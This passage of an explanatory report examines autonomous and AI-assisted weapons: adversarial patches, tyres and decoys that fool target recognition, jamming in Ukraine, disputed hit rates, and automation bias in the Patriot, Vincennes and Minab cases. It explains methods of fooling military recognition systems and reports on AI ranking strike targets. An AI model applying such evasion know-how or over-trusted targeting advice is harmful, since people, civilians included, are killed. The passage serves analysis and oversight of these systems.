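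Adding a second type of sensor can make the weapon harder to fool, but how much it helps depends on how the weapon combines the two. Suppose an opponent can hide a vehicle from the camera half the time and from the heat sensor half the time, independently. If the weapon attacks only when both sensors detect a target, the vehicle escapes 75% of the time, compared with 50% for one sensor. If either sensor is enough, it escapes only 25% of the time. When the opponent instead tries to make a bus look like a tank, requiring both sensors protects the people on the bus better, because the opponent has to fool both.

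The two sensors may not fail independently either. Zhu and colleagues list several earlier designs, including patches and clothing, that attack visible-light and infrared detectors at the same time. A second sensor also adds weight and cost, which matter most for the cheap drones that armies want in large numbers.

Engineers can also add software that looks for suspicious patterns. Woo and Lee suggest checking vehicle surfaces for odd patches and checking whether detections change strangely between video frames. They cite a benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, who showed that even when software finds a patch accurately, the detector may still fail to recognise the object underneath.

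Patches may also be rarer than the enemy vehicles in the first section's road example, so most alarms could be false. If one scene in 1,000 contains a patch, and the software catches 90% of patches but flags 1% of clean scenes, only about 8% of its alarms will be correct. The weapon also needs a rule for what to do after an alarm. If it holds fire, an opponent can protect a truck with any pattern that sets off the alarm, without having to fool the recogniser.

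Every defence has gaps, so armies need people to look for them before the enemy does. The Department of Defense recommends repeated adversarial testing with many kinds of attack, and wants dedicated teams to keep trying to exploit a system after it enters service. It warns that "small but clever adversarial changes" can easily deceive machine-learning components, and that an autonomous system may have no operator to notice a problem. It also admits that there are few proven ways to test how well systems diagnose and reduce such vulnerabilities.

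These tests need staff, equipment and sometimes extra vehicles, because repeated attacks wear out the ones under test. Their results also depend on what the testers assume about the enemy. A team that tries only printed patches could approve a recogniser that responds to yellow triangles. Sofia and colleagues want adversarial testing of European defence AI to begin in 2026 or 2027, with an open benchmark for robustness between 2027 and 2029. Without one, an army choosing between two recognisers may have to compare results from tests that each manufacturer designed itself.

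## What have opponents done against autonomous weapons in combat?

Opponents in Ukraine have mostly fought drones by jamming their radio links and satellite navigation, rather than using calculated patterns like those in the last section. Russia has also laid tyres on its bombers and repainted its ships, and both armies set out decoys, but there is much less evidence that these measures fool target-recognition software in combat. Nearly all these drones are semi-autonomous, meaning that a person picks the target and software only finishes the attack. How they perform against countermeasures is still relevant to autonomous weapons, which rely on similar cameras, trackers and small computers.

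### Jamming links and navigation

A jammer transmits strong noise on a drone's frequencies, which drowns out the pilot's commands and the drone's video. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, Russia uses portable jammers to protect a valuable tank or gun within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones with their own generators to disrupt much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too, according to Colonel Vadym Sukharevskyi, who commanded the country's drone forces at the time.

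Satellite navigation is easy to jam because the signals are very faint when they reach the ground. An opponent can also transmit false signals (spoofing), so that the receiver calculates a wrong position without reporting a fault. Ukraine's long-range drones have to cross a strip of jammers about 60 kilometres wide along the border. A drone flying at 50 metres per second needs 20 minutes to cross it. If the drone held its heading through a steady crosswind of 5 metres per second, it would come out 6 kilometres off course.

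Both sides have therefore built drones that navigate by sight. An onboard computer locates the drone by comparing the camera's picture with stored images of the terrain. International Business Times reports that Ukrainian intelligence believes Russia's V2U drone navigates this way because Ukrainian jamming had worked so well against satellite guidance. This inference is reasonable, but it comes from the side that did the jamming.

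Jamming can't stop a drone from navigating by camera, but bad weather or flying too high can. In a test described in the Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, light rain blurred the lens of a small strike drone and sent it off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. Drones made by the American manufacturer Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because the ground offered too few distinct features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

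### How a drone finishes an attack alone

The VGI-9 is one of the most widely used guidance modules in Ukraine, according to the drone manufacturers CSIS interviewed. The pilot enters a PIN before the flight and then steers towards the target by video, while the screen shows how strong the control signal is compared with the noise. If the drone meets jamming, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds its height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. When the pilot sees the target and locks on to it, the module flies the drone the rest of the way. The pilot can still nudge the drone towards a weak spot in the armour as long as the link lasts.

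The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a module in which one algorithm follows the target from frame to frame while another controls the flight. A neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Simpler trackers follow a patch of pixels and can lose a truck when it drives into shadow or behind a line of trees. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, says that recognising the truck as an object instead of a set of pixels was one of his biggest improvements.

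The pilot has to lock on to the target before the drone comes within range of the jammer. CSIS reports that the range at which software recognises targets has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre in combat. At 300 metres, the drone might already be jammed. If the software recognises the target at 1 kilometre and jamming starts at 300 metres, a drone flying at 30 metres per second gives the pilot about 23 seconds to lock on. It then flies the last 10 seconds without the pilot's control.

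Software also avoids the delay in the video link, which CSIS puts at two to three seconds. A truck travelling at 64 kilometres per hour moves 36 to 53 metres in that time, so a pilot who aims at what he sees will miss.

In exchange, the army gives up the chance to stop the attack in those last 10 seconds. The pilot won't see a child run up to the truck, and he can't correct the mistake if he locked on to the wrong vehicle. The attack also depends on the tracker staying locked on to the target, and netting or smoke that would only worsen a pilot's aim may break the lock.

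### How much does guidance improve the hit rate?

Most published hit rates come from people who make, buy or fly these drones. CSIS collected its figures in interviews, and Azhnyuk, who sells guidance modules, gave his figures to the Kyiv Independent. GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* repeats what an unnamed Ukrainian official told Reuters in 2024.

| Who made the claim | Pilot flies to impact | Software finishes | How they counted |
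|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS, main finding | 10–20% | 70–80% | Interviews; the aim is a "reasonable radius", not an exact point |
| Front-line operators, to CSIS | 10–15% for most missions; 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure | Operators' own accounts |
| Ukrainian official, to Reuters | 30–50% | About 80%, as a forecast | Not stated |
| Azhnyuk, about his own product | 20% | 80% | Preliminary results from one brigade |

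The software's benefit depends on the skill of the pilot who would otherwise fly the drone. If attacks succeed independently, a pilot who hits 15% of the time needs about 6.7 drones per hit, and software that hits 75% of the time needs about 1.3, a cut of four-fifths. A skilled pilot who hits 40% of the time needs 2.5 drones per hit, so the software cuts that number by only about half.

Hit rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. Suppose a unit launches 100 software-guided drones. Forty crash, get lost or find nothing to attack, and the other 60 lock on to a target and score 48 hits. The hit rate is 80% per lock but only 48% per launch. Comparing human pilots' hits per launch with the software's hits per lock would exaggerate what the software adds. A fair test would randomly assign the same crews piloted and software-guided drones and count every launch.

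AI software almost certainly helps Ukrainian drone pilots, although Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, suspects that marketing drives much of the talk about it. The software solves a problem that pilots face every day, and both its users and its sellers say it helps. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot called Mex recalls a strike 20 kilometres away on what looked like a Russian tank, and says his crew could not have hit it without the software. There is much weaker evidence that the improvement is fourfold.

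Forecasts based on these rates deserve even more caution. AI-guided drones made up about 0.5% of the drones that Ukraine bought in 2024, and Bondar estimated that the army wanted to raise that share to at least half in 2025. If half of a fleet becomes four times as likely to hit and the other half stays the same, total hits rise 2.5-fold, well below the "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power" that Breaking Defense (2025) expected from this change.

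### Western drones that failed at the front

In 2022, Russian jamming cut the radio links of Skydio's X2, a reconnaissance drone, and shortened its range. The X2's radio used fixed frequencies because its design followed American military requirements from the early 2010s, when troops in Iraq and Afghanistan faced little or no jamming. Skydio's team admitted this to CSIS, which makes their account more credible than most manufacturers', although they also said they had warned about the problem. Skydio's staff visited Ukraine more than 30 times between 2022 and 2024 and used what they learned to build a drone that resists jamming and can fly without satellite navigation. Skydio has shipped about 1,000 drones to Ukraine.

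People disagree much more about the HX-2, a strike drone made by Helsing, the German firm whose software has flown a Gripen. Militarnyi's *WELT*, which relays a German newspaper's investigation, reports that a Ukrainian document counted five hits in 14 cases. The reasons for the misses included unstable video, a limited ability to acquire targets, and touch controls that forced operators into risky manoeuvres. Russian air defences had little to do with them.

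In January 2026, Bloomberg described a German defence ministry presentation that listed further problems with the HX-2. Only 25% of the drones launched successfully in front-line tests by a Ukrainian regiment, as Kyiv Post relays, and Bloomberg's sources blamed mechanical faults in the catapult. Some of the drones lacked the AI parts for navigation, finding targets and the final approach, according to The Defense Post's *Ukraine, Germany Pause Further Helsing HX-2 Drone Orders After Technical Issues*. Three people also said that jamming repeatedly broke the link to operators, RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine's military rejects German Helsing drones over critical flaw* reports.

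Helsing rejected this account. In The Defense Post's *Helsing Disputes Reports Ukraine Paused HX-2 Drone Orders*, a spokesperson calls Bloomberg's main source "unapproved and unverified" and says the Ukrainian army has ordered more than 1,000 HX-2s. The company's statement in Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing challenges Bloomberg claims, says Ukraine expanding HX-2 orders* mentions requests rather than orders from more than six units. Helsing also says the HX-2 hit its target close to 100% of the time in military trials in Germany, Britain and Kenya.

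Fourteen attempts are too few for a precise estimate. Five hits are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true hit rate from 13% to 65%, but not with one near 100%. If the drone hit 95% of the time, the chance of five or fewer hits would be about three in a billion. If both reports are accurate, either the conditions or the drones must have been very different in combat. Testers worry about this distribution shift, which may be common because most commercial firms can't get access to test ranges with realistic battlefield conditions, as Albon (2025) reports in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*.

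The HX-2's troubles are weak evidence of how well its AI recognises targets. A drone without software for the final approach needs its pilot until impact, so a jammer can stop it like any other piloted drone. If a drone fails to leave its catapult, its target recognition is never tested. An army that checks only the accuracy of target recognition could still buy a weapon that fails for ordinary mechanical reasons.

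Ukraine's remaining stock of the HF-1, an earlier Helsing model, is a rough sign of how much Ukrainian soldiers trusted it. Helsing had delivered around half of the 4,000 drones in its 2024 contract, and about 40% of the shipments were still in Ukraine's inventory, according to the German presentation. Critics in Ukraine considered the HF-1 expensive and ineffective. Armies short of ammunition seldom leave weapons they trust in storage, though drones can go unused for other reasons.

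Some Western drones did better against jamming. In 2024, Shield AI, an American firm, tested its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine against seven powerful jammers running at once. Ukrainian forces then flew it 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it located a battery of Russian anti-aircraft missiles for a rocket strike. This is the company's account, and its engineers were there to help, but the aircraft was operating against a real enemy.

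### Drones that choose their own targets in late 2026

The best-documented case is still the Russian drone that killed three people at Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which relays the New York Times investigation, reports that the drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones with Nvidia computers inside, but their article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* reports that Nvidia confirmed the photographed module was its product.

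A drone following a programmed route could also lack an antenna, so the readable code is still the strongest evidence that this drone chose a target. Bondar said this would be the first documented case of its kind if the findings were confirmed.

The drone hit the wall of a building next to the petrol station and did not reach the propane tanks. If the investigators are right about its target, the software may have recognised the tanks, as it was trained to do, but failed to steer the drone to them. In that case, even perfect target recognition would not have prevented the deaths. People had also decided to send a drone trained to find propane tanks to a petrol station in a city.

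It is unclear how many autonomous drones Russia uses. According to the Ukrainian broadcaster 24 Kanal, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, reported an attack by a Molniya drone without a control antenna on 1 July and later said that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been testing them there since May. These accounts may both be true, because the Molniya, made of plywood, foam and aluminium tubes, is cheap enough to test in large numbers. There is less evidence that another Russian drone, the MS001, is autonomous. TechSpot reported that the claim that it can see, decide and strike without commands comes from a Ukrainian general's LinkedIn post.

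Ukraine is testing drones that choose their own targets in Crimea, according to its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests, but an earlier Ukrainian test may have killed people. Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) summarises a New Scientist report from June 2026, in which a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry described drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024 and treats it as unconfirmed.

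Tom's Hardware quotes the industry figure, Kokhanovskyy, as saying that the drones had no connection and sent no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". If the drones sent no video, someone must have learned of the deaths another way, perhaps from a second drone. Without a record from that other source, the Chasiv Yar case rests on one insider's claim, whereas investigators at Zaporizhzhia have hardware and code.

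These cases remain exceptions. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reported that drones in Ukraine were increasingly able to choose targets when jamming cut off their pilots. But *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) found that same month that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. Armies do not let every drone that can choose targets do so. One reason may be that drones in Ukraine mostly carry cheap, analogue cameras. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that software trained on their pictures could tell a tank from a person, but not a soldier from a civilian or a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one.

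### Tyres, paint and decoys

A drone that neither sends nor receives radio signals has no link for a jammer to cut. The radio detectors that people near the front carry can't pick it up either, and Beskrestnov told those people that the detectors would no longer save them. Opponents can only shoot the drone down, block its path or mislead its camera.

People in Zaporizhzhia have tried both confusing drones' cameras and putting up physical barriers. They placed plastic sheets at different angles around petrol station tanks to confuse the cameras, according to Yeniçağ's *Savaş alanında korkutan milat*, a Turkish report that doesn't indicate whether the sheets work. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, claims that protective structures prevented deaths and injuries among staff when a drone hit one station, Censor.net reports. A barrier can work no matter how the drone found its target.

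The best-known attempt to mislead a machine's camera is Russia's practice of laying car tyres on parked bombers. A satellite photographed them on a Tu-95 at the Engels air base on 28 August 2023. Some observers thought the tyres were shields against small drones, while others thought they would confuse missiles that compare their camera's view with a stored image. DroneXL (2024) reported that by October 2024 satellites had also photographed bombers with up to 20 tyres on each wing at Olenya, inside the Arctic Circle.

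In September 2024, Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, gave the second explanation, that the tyres confuse image recognition. If you put tyres on the wings, she said, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". According to Business Insider, she offered this as a classic unclassified example in a discussion of AI. She was describing how such models behave, and her published remarks include no test result and no case of a missile missing. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* treats her remarks as confirmation, but they show only that an American official claimed this was Russia's purpose, and any effect in combat is an inference.

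The inference is plausible because tyres, like the random roof patterns in the last section, cover a surface with something rare in the training pictures. But Ukrainian engineers could see the same satellite photographs and add tyre-covered bombers to their training data. A missile that compares the scene with one stored image may be easier to fool than a network trained on thousands, though the missile's makers could also update that image.

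Russia also painted large parts of its Black Sea warships black, with paint that suppresses infrared radiation. The War Zone's *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* infers that the paint was meant to protect the ships from Storm Shadow, a cruise missile that Ukraine had begun to use, by breaking up their outlines. Its analysts based this on the timing and the missile's design, and had no measurements of how often painted ships escaped.

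Decoys give target-recognition software something false to find. Both armies set out inflatable tanks and fake artillery, and a drone that hits one can't go on to hit a real gun. If a field contains ten guns and ten perfect decoys, half of the attacks are wasted on average. A heat camera can help an operator judge whether a vehicle has run recently, but a heater inside a decoy can make it look as if it has.

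CSIS is inconsistent about how well software copes with decoys. In its main findings, it claims that AI sees through decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye. But it also puts them first in its list of current problems and warns that they confuse both algorithms and operators. It gives no error rates for either to support its claim that software does better.

### How long does a measured hit rate last?

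Each side adapts to the other's successes. Jammers led to self-guided drones, which gave opponents a reason to hide from cameras, and engineers now retrain their recognition software on the new disguises. The few documented intervals vary widely. CSIS found that an opponent can copy hardware within weeks, but encrypted software takes longer. Fitting one Ukrainian guidance kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month. At Zaporizhzhia, only five days passed between Beskrestnov's first report and the deadly strike. Skydio took about two years to recover from jamming.

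While an enemy is introducing a countermeasure, including older results in an estimate of a weapon's hit rate reduces the margin of error but makes the estimate more out of date. Suppose a drone hits 80% of unprotected vehicles but only 40% of those with a new kind of cover. Each week the enemy fits the cover to another tenth of its vehicles, so the hit rate falls by 4 percentage points a week and reaches 40% in the tenth week. By then, an army that makes 50 attacks a week has 500 results, with an average hit rate of 58% and a margin of error of about 4 points. That average is 18 points too high for the coming week. An estimate from the latest week alone would be right on average, but its margin of error would be about 14 points.

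Rare errors are even harder to measure. It would take 3,000 attacks without a wrongful one to support the claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrongful. At 50 attacks a week, that is more than a year, and by then both the enemy's disguises and the drone's software will have changed several times. Operators can judge how far to trust the drone only if someone keeps telling them what it has done recently and against which disguises.

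### Are people any harder to fool?

Decoys also deceive human pilots, as defenders of autonomous weapons point out, and self-guided drones can reduce the number wasted on them. If a crew attacks a rubber tank until it scores a hit, a pilot who hits 15% of the time uses about seven drones, while software that hits 75% of the time uses one or two. But in most of today's drones a person still chooses the target, so the software hits whatever deceived that person. To find out whether people or target-recognition software are deceived more often, both would have to be tested on the same decoys, and CSIS reports no such test.

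Human mistakes also vary more. A decoy that fools one copy of a recogniser is likely to fool the others, but a pilot may recognise a false gun that fooled another pilot.

Defenders add that engineers can update software faster than an army can retrain its crews. This is clearly true of flying. Learning to fly a small attack drone by hand takes many hours, but soldiers can learn to use a self-guided one in 30 minutes to a day, and an update can improve the guidance in every drone that receives it. Ukrainian companies also train small image-recognition models on small sets of pictures. In Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*, Bondar describes these models as cheaper and easier to update.

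Software updates may not prepare drones for a new decoy as quickly as a warning prepares human crews. An officer can send every crew a photograph of a new inflatable gun and tell them to look for missing wheel tracks, and the crews can act on it that evening. Engineers have to collect and label pictures of the gun, retrain the recognition software, check that it still recognises real guns, and load the new version on to drones that may already be in crates near the front. An update also cannot replace a broken catapult or add detail that a cheap camera did not record.

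## Does a human supervisor catch the machine's mistakes?

People who supervise a weapon catch some of its mistakes, but they often have too little time or know only what the machine has shown them about the target. They also make their own mistakes and sometimes overrule the machine when it is right.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, an American Patriot missile hit a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both men on board. Patriot is a ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. Its computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

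The Patriot battery's computer classified objects by how they flew and whether they answered a coded radio query (identification friend or foe, or IFF). According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than only those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria when it began its descent. It also gave no IFF reply, most likely because a power supply had failed without triggering a cockpit warning. All coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery didn't have it loaded.

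The crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile heading straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and gave them little practice at spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider airspace. The crew decided to fire, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the machine they were supposed to check. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that an American inquiry found the crew had followed the existing procedures and rules of engagement.

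Commanders then wanted a second check before any launch. Patriot units put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode, so nothing could fire until somebody made a launcher ready. Days later, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track, and the officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, he only meant to prepare, but because the computers were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for the missile with its seeker, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

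The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The Board concluded that Patriot's largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for airspace with many friendly aircraft, and it asked for operators to be more involved and have more control. It also criticised the friend-or-foe identification system, which had already performed badly in many exercises.

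This is the same base-rate problem as in the first section's road example. Two wrongful shots in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, but those two shots made up 18% of Patriot's 11 engagements. An operator could watch the computer handle friendly aircraft correctly for weeks and still be wrong to trust the rare symbol that meant "missile".

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s, later led the army's efforts to make Patriot operators more vigilant. He blames unwarranted trust. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 made the army complacent, and it then used less experienced crews and trained them less. He thinks an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even if the rules require human control. Hawley had warned of this in 1992, so he has an interest in being proved right, but the British inquiry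 and the Defense Science Board also criticised the training.

### When the crew overrules good data

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The US Navy's own inquiry describes a less clear-cut case, in which Aegis recorded an aircraft that was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, while members of the crew reported a fighter descending towards them. In both accounts, the crew misread data that were largely correct.

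Telling operators to be more sceptical would prevent some accidents and cause others. Scepticism about Patriot's classifications might have saved three people, but in the Aegis case the crew might have avoided killing 290 people by trusting the system's data more.

People can also be slow to stop an attack after they learn that something is wrong. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us" and that word spread of a possible friendly-fire incident. The officer in charge did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement. The case doesn't show that software made the original error, but a supervised autonomous weapon depends on somebody giving that same order, usually in much less than five minutes.

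### Over-trust, under-trust and boredom

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of useful automation "disuse". The Patriot crews misused their system, while the Vincennes crew came closer to disuse. Lee and See, in *Trust in Automation* (2004), pointed out that an operator's trust stays calibrated only if it changes with the machine's capability, for example from one task to another.

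A simple calculation shows when an operator should give way. Suppose he identifies 72% of targets correctly on his own, there are only two possible answers, and the machine makes its errors independently of his. If the machine is right 90% of the time and the two disagree, the probability that the machine is right is

(0.90 × 0.28) / (0.90 × 0.28 + 0.10 × 0.72) = 0.78.

The operator should change his answer. If the machine is only guessing, the same formula gives 0.28, and he should keep his answer. He can't apply this rule unless he knows how accurate the machine is in the situation at hand, which earlier sections showed is hard to measure.

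Supervisors are less likely to catch a mistake after a long period of correct operation. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the army's air defence centre, described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley explains that people find it very hard to stay vigilant when nothing unusual happens. When something goes wrong, they are slow to notice it and then have to work out what is happening before they can act sensibly.

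Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. These errors include acting on the machine's wrong advice (errors of commission) and failing to act because it raised no alarm (errors of omission).

Checking also has drawbacks, which give people a reason to stop. *The Development of Overtrust* models this with an imaginary holiday in which a robot feeds the volunteer's cat, and telephoning home to check on it means missing a jungle trip. The robot fails after a number of successful feedings. An operator who checks a weapon's decisions might lose a target or make a commander impatient.

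A supervisor may feel justified in no longer checking the machine's recommendations long before the evidence supports it. After 300 correct recommendations in a row, the supervisor can conclude only that the error rate is probably below 1%, by the rule of three. At an error rate just under 1%, about ten of the next 1,000 targets the machine proposes could be wrong.

### What the experiments found

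In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in 9,000 adults from nine countries: the United States, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, Britain, China and Russia. Each person identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Automation bias was highest among people with a little knowledge, and levelled off among those who knew the most.

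In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed it. They compared those 236 with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated.

This result is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that military training caused the difference. West Point selects its students, more than half of those invited didn't take part, and the comparison group came from nine countries. Cadets also haven't yet worked for months with a machine that is nearly always right.

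In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found a much stronger tendency to defer to the machine. In their first experiment, 135 participants took part in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could make mistakes, but they didn't know that its advice was random.

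When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about whether to kill in 61.9%. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. When the robot agreed, they kept their answer 98.8% of the time. It made no difference whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen.

When the robot disagreed, the participants were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a correct one. They reversed an estimated 72% of their wrong answers and about 53% of their correct ones, assuming their first answers were as accurate in those rounds as in the others. They were also more likely to keep an answer when they felt confident in it. Many of those who changed their answers may have reasoned sensibly from the false assumption that the robot was more accurate than they were. They could not check this assumption because nobody told them during the task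 whether they or the robot had been right. The experiment therefore shows how people behave when they cannot learn how much to trust a machine, which is common among people who approve strikes and rarely learn what they hit.

People seem more cautious when they describe their own trust. Kahn and colleagues summarise surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, which found that some groups of military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". In *Robots in the moral loop*, a 2025 field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant who had a robot adviser described following it blindly. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." But these are people's own accounts of their reasoning, and someone who distrusts a machine's moral judgement may still trust it to recognise objects.

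Experiments with volunteers at a screen can show that a tendency exists and which conditions strengthen it, but not how often an army's own reviewers will approve a wrong target. Holbrook and colleagues say that their task doesn't model real targeting procedures. Soldiers have training, colleagues and sources of information that the volunteers lacked, and much more to lose from an error. They also face fatigue, fear and months of routine, which a 12-minute survey can't reproduce. These differences could make the real error rate higher or lower.

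### How many errors get past a reviewer?

Suppose software proposes 200 targets, 10 of which are errors, and a person reviews each one.

| | Errors rejected | Errors left | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 10 | 5% |
| Reviewer who rejects 20% of errors | 2 | 8 | 4% |
| Reviewer who rejects 80% of errors | 8 | 2 | 1% |

The last column assumes that the reviewer approves all 190 correct targets. A reviewer who rejected 80% of all targets at random would also leave only two errors, but would reject 152 correct targets. An army that wants to know whether its reviewers help has to measure both the wrong targets they approve and the correct targets they reject.

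The share of errors a reviewer finds depends partly on the time spent on each target. In a rough model, the chance of finding an error in the next second stays constant throughout the search. A reviewer who finds 80% of errors in five minutes would then find a share of 1 − e^(−t/3.1) after t minutes, or only 20% in 42 seconds. Reviewing all 200 targets would take nearly 17 hours at five minutes each and 2 hours and 20 minutes at 42 seconds each. The faster review would save about 14 hours but let six more wrong targets through.

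Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified to members of the US Congress on 16 September 2026, at a Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission hearing on military AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). She said that AI had cut the time for some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes, and doubted that a person supervising several systems could recognise a wrong recommendation in time. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. The supervisor may also lack the information or the ability to challenge the machine.

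Her testimony didn't include error rates. Faster processing doesn't have to mean less review. If software saves an analyst an hour of collecting pictures, he could spend that hour examining them. But commanders can also use the time to attack more targets, and the Pentagon's 2023 AI strategy lists "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" as a goal.

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) reported at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials. A later UN-backed inquiry counted 157, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

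The school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval installation. It had been inside the compound until a wall separated them sometime between 2013 and 2016, and by 2026 it had its own website. Anyone who looked at recent satellite pictures could have seen a playground and separate entrances.

The fullest account of how the strike happened comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg, as relayed in the New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a military facility. Planners had to assess more than 1,000 targets within days. The strike proposal passed through intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders,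 who all remained highly confident in the classification. The US Central Command team meant to reduce civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and it did not review the site.

There is good evidence that American forces used AI heavily in the campaign. They processed intelligence with Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, which ranked targets and drafted legal justifications.

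Maven's part in choosing the school isn't established. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Former military officials told Semafor in March that people were to blame for giving Maven outdated data. Both could be true, since software that ranks entries from a database will also rank any that are wrong. None of the reporting shows that a machine ordered the attack on its own. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said on 23 October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

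Officials told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. This is the most important claim for this section, but it is unproven. If it is true, the staff made an error of omission by taking the lack of a warning as a sign that all was well. Palantir replies that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in them, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame. Both sides have reasons to protect themselves, and nobody outside can yet check their accounts against the inquiry's report, which may take time to be released. The military took more than 20 months to release its report on the F/A-18 that a Patriot system shot down, according to a Washington Post article in the AI Incident Database.

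Military Times reports that Maven correctly identifies objects roughly 60% of the time. This figure is often cited in the debate, but it measures image recognition and proves little about Minab. People had already listed the school's fixed location as military, so an error in that record could have led to the strike even if Maven's image recognition were perfect.

The law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, and the UN-backed inquiry found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. A reviewer with a recent photograph and a few minutes probably could have caught the error, though that is a separate question from who should answer for the attack.

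### Do the usual remedies work?

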